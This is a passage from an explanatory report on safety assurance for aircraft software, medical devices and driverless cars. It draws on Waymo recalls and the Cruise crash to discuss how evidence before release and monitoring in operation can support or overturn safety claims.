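At level A, someone other than the developer must verify 30 of the 71 objectives. At level D, this applies to only two.

The coverage rules require more tests at each level from C to A. Suppose a program contains the line "brake if a person is ahead and moving, or if a sensor has failed". Level C needs only one test, in which the program brakes. Level B needs a second test in which it does not brake. Level A needs at least four tests, which must show that each of the three conditions can change the result while the other two stay the same. Testing every combination of the conditions would take eight.

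The grading still relies on expert judgement. Nobody has shown that software meeting 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours, or that software meeting 62 fails at a particular higher rate. The best evidence for the scheme is the good record of airliner software, which includes decades of experience with similar designs.

#### When a proof can replace a test

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in 2011, explains how developers can use formal methods to meet some of DO-178C's objectives. Developers receive "certification credit" for a proof when the authority accepts it where it would otherwise expect a review or a test. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some unit tests on software for the A380.

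To earn credit, the developer must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and a sound method, which is one that never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer must also state and justify every assumption. An analysis tool that replaces or automates part of the required work may itself need qualification.

Coverage measurements reveal code that no test has run, which may be code that no requirement calls for. A developer that replaces tests with proofs must find such code another way, by showing that the requirements specify what the program does for every input and that the program contains no unexplained code or unintended data flows. If the proof concerns source code, the developer must also show that the proven property still holds after the code is compiled.

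Regulators still require some tests on the real flight computer, because a proof about a program cannot show that the program and the hardware work together.

#### Guidance on learned components

Meeting the objectives in DO-178C shows little about how a neural network behaves. The network's code performs mostly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single image may run nearly every statement. A developer could achieve full statement coverage with one picture of an empty runway without learning anything about how the network performs in rain.

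The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an alternative called learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers must define the operational design domain of the learned component and show that the training and test data are complete and representative of it. They must also document the training, show that performance carries over to new data, and verify the network again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

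The FAA took a similarly cautious approach in its 2024 roadmap, which plans to begin with lower-risk uses and extend the agency's methods as it gains experience. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Learned AI is easier to assure because assessors can examine the same version that flies.

Neither approach solves the main problem with TaxiNet, whose performance changed greatly with the weather and the position of the sun. Requiring representative data is sensible, but someone still has to know which conditions affect performance.

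### Medicine: simulated patients before real ones

An artificial pancreas is a controller that reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin can make a person with type 1 diabetes unconscious or kill them within hours, while too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

Researchers used to test automatic insulin controllers on animals before the first trials on people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for those animal trials. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, who helped develop the simulator, described it in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). It has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of equations for how glucose from a meal enters the blood, how the liver releases more, how injected insulin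 spreads from under the skin, and how strongly the body responds to it. The simulator also models the glucose sensor's errors and the pump's behaviour.

The virtual patients differ because a controller that suits the average person can endanger others. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose by 30 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in one patient and by 90 in another. If both start at 140, the first falls to a safe 110 and the second to a dangerous 50. Tests on a few dogs or pigs would not show how much people vary in this way, which was a major argument for the simulator.

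Under the FDA's decision, good results in the simulator could justify a first study on people, but not the sale of a device. Kovatchev and colleagues themselves warned that success in simulation does not guarantee success in patients. The simulator was mainly useful for ruling out poor controllers and testing the others in extreme situations.

#### What the human trials had to show

The first studies took place in hospital, with doctors ready to intervene. In one, 20 adults had 5 episodes of low blood glucose at night with a controller that the researchers had designed and tuned in simulation, compared with 23 on their usual treatment. Later trials had to show that the benefits continued in ordinary life, where people exercise, miscount what they eat and forget to charge the pump.

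The main trial of Control-IQ, a commercial system that drew on the Virginia research, lasted six months and had 168 participants. Of these, 112 used the system and 56 used a sensor and a pump without automatic control. The share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and remained at 59% in the other group. The FDA authorised the system in December 2019.

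The trial was much better at showing benefit than at ruling out rare harm. No participant had severe low blood glucose, but 112 people followed for half a year amount to only 56 patient-years, so by the zero-failure formula the true rate could still be about 5 per 100 patient-years. One user of the system developed ketoacidosis after a failure in the equipment that carries insulin from the pump into the body. Improving the control algorithm's performance in simulation would not have helped, because the insulin was not reaching the patient.

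Diabetes was an unusually good subject for simulation. The controller acts mainly on one quantity, blood glucose, and researchers had decades of measurements of how it responds to food and insulin. The simulator also replaced animal tests, which are weak evidence about people, and supervised trials followed. A simulated city that replaced most road testing would have to represent far more varied behaviour, and often no comparable safeguard would follow.

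#### How much credibility a model needs

The FDA set out a general method in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). A manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer and exactly how the model will help. It then judges the model's risk by how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. It sets credibility goals to match that risk and gathers evidence that the model meets them.

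The same model can therefore need different amounts of evidence in different uses. An insulin simulator might help decide whether ten adults can begin a hospital study, where doctors will be present to correct a mistake. If a manufacturer used it in place of the main trial, the model would have far more influence over the decision, and an error could affect thousands of people at home. The manufacturer would then need much closer comparisons with human data.

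The guidance lists eight kinds of credibility evidence, including checks of the code, comparisons with laboratory results and with measurements in living bodies, and comparisons between a virtual population and a real one. It sets no universal limit on error because the acceptable error depends on how the model is used. It covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it offers little direct help with a learned simulator.

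#### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

The FDA also asked for assurance cases, in response to problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or nutrients into the body. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. Some of the problems came from simple design errors. On certain pumps, the software could register one key press as two, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres per hour might set the pump to 100.

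The FDA recommended in draft guidance in 2010, and again in the final version in 2014, that manufacturers of infusion pumps submit a safety assurance case with their application. Most new pumps enter the American market on the basis that they are substantially equivalent to a pump already on sale, which is weak evidence of safety when existing pumps have caused many problems. An assurance case requires the manufacturer to connect each hazard, such as a repeated key press, to a measure that controls it and to evidence that the measure works. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

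### How the required evidence rises with the stakes

The three sectors increase the demand for evidence in different ways:

| Sector | What determines the demand | What changes as the stakes rise |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | The worst outcome of a failure | More objectives, stricter coverage and more independent checks |
| Medical simulation | The model's influence and the harm from a wrong decision | More rigorous validation, and trials on people for important claims |
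| Automated driving under the UN rules | The manufacturer's argument and the assessor's judgement | No fixed scale; wider operating conditions need more scenarios |

Aviation has the most predictable scale, because a manufacturer knows which objectives it will have to meet before it writes any code. The FDA's scale for models requires more judgement, but unlike the aviation levels, it explicitly accounts for how much other evidence supports the decision.

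Carmakers use a graded scale for some parts of the vehicle. ISO 26262 sets four levels for electronic functions according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it. The last factor means much less when there is no driver. For the whole vehicle, the UN rules set the same general requirement for a slow campus shuttle as for a lorry on a motorway. An assessor can and should expect more evidence for the lorry, but no table defines how much more. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wants validation requirements that increase with risk.

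None of these scales directly accounts for the number of machines, which matters greatly when they share the same software. At the EU's indicative rate of one death per 10 million hours, 100 vehicles that each drive 10 hours a day would cause one death in about 27 years, while 100,000 vehicles would cause about 36 a year. If the true rate is ten times higher, the small fleet will probably not reveal this for years, but the large one will kill about 365 people a year. A sensible rule would therefore require stronger evidence before each large expansion. Waymo's Safety Board can cap a fleet's mileage for a similar reason, but the company chooses those caps itself.

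### Leaving uncertainty for the road

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about how autonomous vehicles behave. Eriksson identifies three changes in the EU regulation, which limits vehicles to an operational design domain, evaluates the behaviour of the whole system rather than the workings of its parts, and relies on road tests and monitoring after sale. The third change blurs the line between testing and deployment. In his view, the public has become the subject of an expanding laboratory experiment.

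He is right about the uncertainty, but no available method of approval would remove it. Aircraft and medical devices also enter service with some doubts unresolved, and their regulators continue to collect reports. The Commission presents monitoring as a supplement to tests and documentation, needed because the systems are so complex. Waiting until no doubt remained would delay approval indefinitely, which would do harm if the vehicles turned out to be safer than human drivers.

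The criticism is stronger on consent. The people who tested the artificial pancreas knew the risks, agreed to take part and could leave, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless car hasn't agreed to take part in a test. This is a good reason to limit the first fleets, define in advance what would stop an expansion, and publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge the decision.

A dispute in the Netherlands shows how far practice can be from that last condition. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving and has since promoted the system's adoption across the EU. Despite its name, the system only assists a driver, who must pay constant attention, so it falls outside Regulation 185. RDW has refused to explain publicly how it evaluated the system or why it considers it safe, according to the Reuters report *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators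 Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026).

RDW says it is withholding information because publication would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. Reuters had also reported that Tesla gave several European regulators inflated US safety figures. RDW replied that it did not rely on those figures and had done its own extensive testing on closed tracks and public roads, but did not specify how it measured safety. European experts on vehicle safety law told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much.

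Regulators shouldn't withhold all of a safety case just because publishing it in full may expose a company's legitimate secrets, such as the design of its software, or help someone attack the system. For the highest-risk medical devices, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness, including trial results and adverse events, while keeping trade secrets confidential. RDW could likewise publish its criteria, the number and type of tests, and the failures it found. Without these, other countries have to trust RDW's judgement, and outsiders can't check whether the system performs on the road as RDW expected.

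## What has deployment revealed that evidence before release did not?

Waymo publishes enough about its driverless taxis for outsiders to check part of their safety record, and the crash figures are good. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company puts its cars' rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers. An earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. At intersections, the cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). The researchers divided crashes into eleven types and found none in which the cars did significantly worse.

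An interval matters even more for serious crashes, because they are few. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had 2. That is 95% fewer, but with only 2 crashes the true reduction could be anywhere from 82%, which would still be a large benefit, to 99%.

The comparison calls for caution, partly because Waymo's own staff made it using mileage that the company supplied. The crashes come from reports that manufacturers must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can recheck them. In January 2025 Waymo (2025) corrected a data file that had marked eight injury crashes as having no reported injury, although the published crash rates had been right. The human figures come mainly from police records, which follow different reporting rules and miss many minor crashes. Human drivers also include people who are drunk or in old cars without modern safety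 equipment, so the benefit over a sober taxi driver in a new car would be smaller.

For an assurance case, the main limitation of a crash rate is that it counts only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus and closed-lane failures described below, so those failures do not affect its crash rate.

### Driving past stopped school buses

Drivers who have to stop for an American school bus must wait while it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm to let children on or off. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The new release changed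 how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on to clear the path.

Deployment disproved the claim that a car waiting for a school bus stays where it is until the bus retracts its arm. Both rules were sensible, but a change in prediction brought them into conflict. Engineers therefore probably did not adequately test the new release against every claim that depended on prediction. Public records do not show whether Waymo simulated school buses with that release, or whether the simulated buses waited long enough to trigger the feature.

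Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault.

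Waymo pointed out in the recall report that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is only partly reassuring, because a child can step out from in front of the bus, where the sensors cannot see. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passings. In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

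The update did not stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports five more incidents in Austin in November 2025. Waymo was still installing the update until the 17th, so some of those cars may have had the old software. Old software cannot explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

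Either the remedy did not fully correct the fault, or the cars had another fault. NHTSA has not yet determined which. Waymo's report refers to "successful validation" of the update but does not describe the tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo tested the new software in simulations of the Austin incidents.

Operating data could have shown quickly whether the update helped. The twelve citations between 25 September and 14 November average about 1.7 a week. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of two normal school weeks without a citation would have been only about 3.5%, so two such weeks would have been good evidence of improvement, though not that the fault was gone. Waymo told Axios it believed the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, but many human drivers break this law, so the cars could do better than them and still fail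 the claim.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones followed two groups of incidents, listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

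The company restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles and gave them software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

According to Rivers, the documents for the next recall list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. These include three cars entering a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban took effect on 11 November. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in other states, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488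 vehicles. It was still developing a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Deployment disproved the claim that the cars recognise closed lanes and stay out of them. By November, Waymo had 13 real examples from April and May, so the scenario was no longer missing. The more likely gap is that engineers had tested the remedy on too few kinds of closure. Public records do not show how many arrangements of cones, signs and work vehicles Waymo simulated before it let the cars back onto freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo uses closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads when it expands, but those steps did not prevent this failure either.

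The dates suggest that the cars entered no closed lanes between 25 June and 1 October, so the remedy may have appeared to work for 14 weeks. The number and variety of closures the cars met in that period matter more than its length.

The incidents also came in clusters, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones. Seven cars at one closure are therefore not seven independent trials, although each may endanger workers. A fleet operator could close a stretch of road to all its cars as soon as one goes wrong there. The June report does not give the times of the incidents, so it is unclear whether this would have stopped the later cars.

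### Police officers who direct traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

The claim that the car obeys a person directing traffic failed, probably because of a wrong model of people. A human driver understands that an order to wait still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer, but the car may have treated the order as over once it lost sight of the signal.

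The car that tried to pass the California Highway Patrol on 6 November probably exposed a similar gap. The officers were conducting a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that patrol cars do this by weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while crews clear debris ahead. Hogan was confused the first time he encountered one but stayed behind the police. Software that detects only a slow, erratic vehicle might try to overtake it.

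Public records do not show whether Waymo had simulated traffic breaks or officers who disappear from view. The collision-avoidance tests it described in 2022 may not have included them, because those tests started with a road user who forces the car to brake or swerve urgently.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

An earlier crash seriously injured a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

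Pulling out of traffic is reasonable after a minor bump, but the claim that it is also safe after other collisions proved false. The missing scenario was probably a person trapped under the car, though public records do not show whether Cruise had simulated one. When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November, it estimated that a similar crash could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, five million miles of test driving would have had only a 5% to 39% chance of revealing the problem. An engineer could have found it without test driving by asking what might be under the car after a collision.

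Cruise's response process then failed too. Its first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the same year. An assurance case that relies on in-service monitoring therefore needs evidence that the company reports bad news promptly and completely.

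### Indicators with limits attached

Operating data can improve a case only if someone has decided in advance which claims the data could undermine. Safety performance indicators serve this purpose. The indicators below are illustrations based on the failures above. Neither Waymo nor Cruise is known to use them.

| Claim | Indicator | Response if the indicator exceeds its limit |
|---|---|---|
| The car waits until the school bus retracts its stop arm | Early departures per 10,000 stops for a bus | Avoid streets near schools at the start and end of the school day |
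| The car stays out of closed lanes | Entries per 1,000 closures that the cars meet | Close the road to the whole fleet, then suspend freeway driving |
| The car obeys a person directing traffic | Movements against a signal, including while something hides the person | Route cars around the intersection |
| The car moves after a collision only if nobody is under it or beside it | Post-collision movements without a clear view of the ground | Keep cars still after every collision |

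Each rate is per encounter rather than per mile. A car might drive thousands of miles between school buses, so a per-mile improvement in August could simply reflect the school holidays.

The limit has to separate bad luck from a false claim. Suppose the case allows 1 early departure per 10,000 stops and the fleet makes 2,000 such stops a week, so the expected number is 0.2 a week. If the claim is true, the probability of two or more early departures in the same week is 1.8%, so a rule that reopens the claim after two in a week would raise a false alarm less than once a year on average. If the true rate is ten times higher, the rule has a 59% chance of detecting it in the first week and an 84% chance within two weeks. A single severe event, such as a car passing a bus while a child is crossing, should be enough to reopen the claim whatever the count.

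A reopened claim counts as unsupported, like one with an unresolved defeater, so the developer must restrict operation until new evidence supports it again. Waymo did something like this on freeways, and also after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the flooding problem. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA. The school-bus recall report describes a software update but no restriction on where or when the cars drove in the meantime. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law.

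Indicators work over days or weeks, but a runtime monitor can act while a car is still approaching the cones. The June software had such a monitor, which slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. But if the perception software does not recognise the zone, a monitor that uses the same perception will probably miss it too. A list of planned closures or a warning from another car would be a more independent check.

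### A case that changes with the evidence

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, by Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), describes how software could help keep a whole assurance case up to date. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. If radiation exceeds one threshold, the robot slows down, and if it exceeds a higher one, the robot stops and waits for people to retrieve it. A model checker explored all 209 states in the safety controller's model and found none in which the controller gets stuck.

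The researchers label each claim that depends on what happens in operation. One kind of monitor checks an assumption, for example about sensor data, and if the assumption fails, it reopens the claim and attaches the log. Another tracks a confidence score and reopens the claim if the score falls below a set value, such as 0.95.

When the robot or its software changes, engineers collect the changes, the monitors' logs, incident reports and reopened claims. They use the links between claims and evidence to classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. They then plan a new proof, simulation or manual review for the invalid and uncertain claims, starting with those that matter most for safety or take the least work to recheck.

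So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. When an engineer saves a changed requirement, a plug-in reruns the probability calculations and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers still add the monitoring labels by hand. The team leaves the monitors, confidence score updates, automatic change analysis and support for learned components to future work. The confidence score may be the hardest part to justify, since methods for calculating confidence in a case have often produced implausible results. Counts of failures per encounter would be easier to defend.

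Even without those tools, tracing claims to components could have helped with Waymo's August 2025 release. If the case had recorded that the school-bus claim depended on predicting other road users' intentions, the change to prediction would have made that claim uncertain before release. But nearly every driving decision depends on prediction, so the same analysis might have marked most of the case as uncertain. The developer would then need a large set of automatic tests, starting with the most dangerous situations.

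A fix also needs new evidence. For the school-bus update, engineers could replay every recorded incident in closed-loop simulation, then vary the position of the bus, the length of the stop and the surrounding traffic. They should also check whether the car now waits when it should move. The update gave waiting for a school bus priority over keeping out of another vehicle's way, so they would need to test what the car does when an ambulance comes up behind it. They could then release the update to a few cars in a city where schools are open, and check whether any car sets off too soon before they expand the release.

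### What operating data cannot establish

Because deaths are rare, it takes a long time to learn from mileage whether driverless cars cause fewer of them. At two million miles a week, the 272 million miles without a death that RAND's method requires would take about 2.6 years. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for only about two months, so most of those miles would come from other versions.

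The record also depends on where the company lets its cars drive. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas before the suspension. Withdrawing from roads or weather that the cars handle badly is the right decision for safety, but it can lower the crash rate without any improvement in the software. The later record then supports a claim only about the conditions in which the cars still drive.

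Incidents are reported only if someone notices them. Austin's schools documented 19 cases of the cars passing school buses, and Atlanta's documented six. The cars may have behaved worse in Austin, met more buses there, or had more witnesses. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, it knew of one incident, in Atlanta, but judged from the fleet's mileage that there had very likely been earlier ones.

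After some events, it is also unclear whether a claim failed. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA. A pedestrian appearing from behind a parked vehicle is a standard test scenario, so this kind of event was foreseen. Even if the car braked faster than a person could have, investigators would still have to ask whether it should have been driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time.

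Collecting this evidence also endangers people who never agreed to take part, such as children crossing in front of a bus and crews working behind cones. Hogan expects Waymo's cars to learn the social side of driving "recall by recall". Some discoveries will have to be made that way, because no team can imagine everything people do on a street. But school buses, lane closures and officers at intersections are ordinary parts of driving, and a developer can stage all of them on a closed track with a hired bus, some cones and an actor in uniform.
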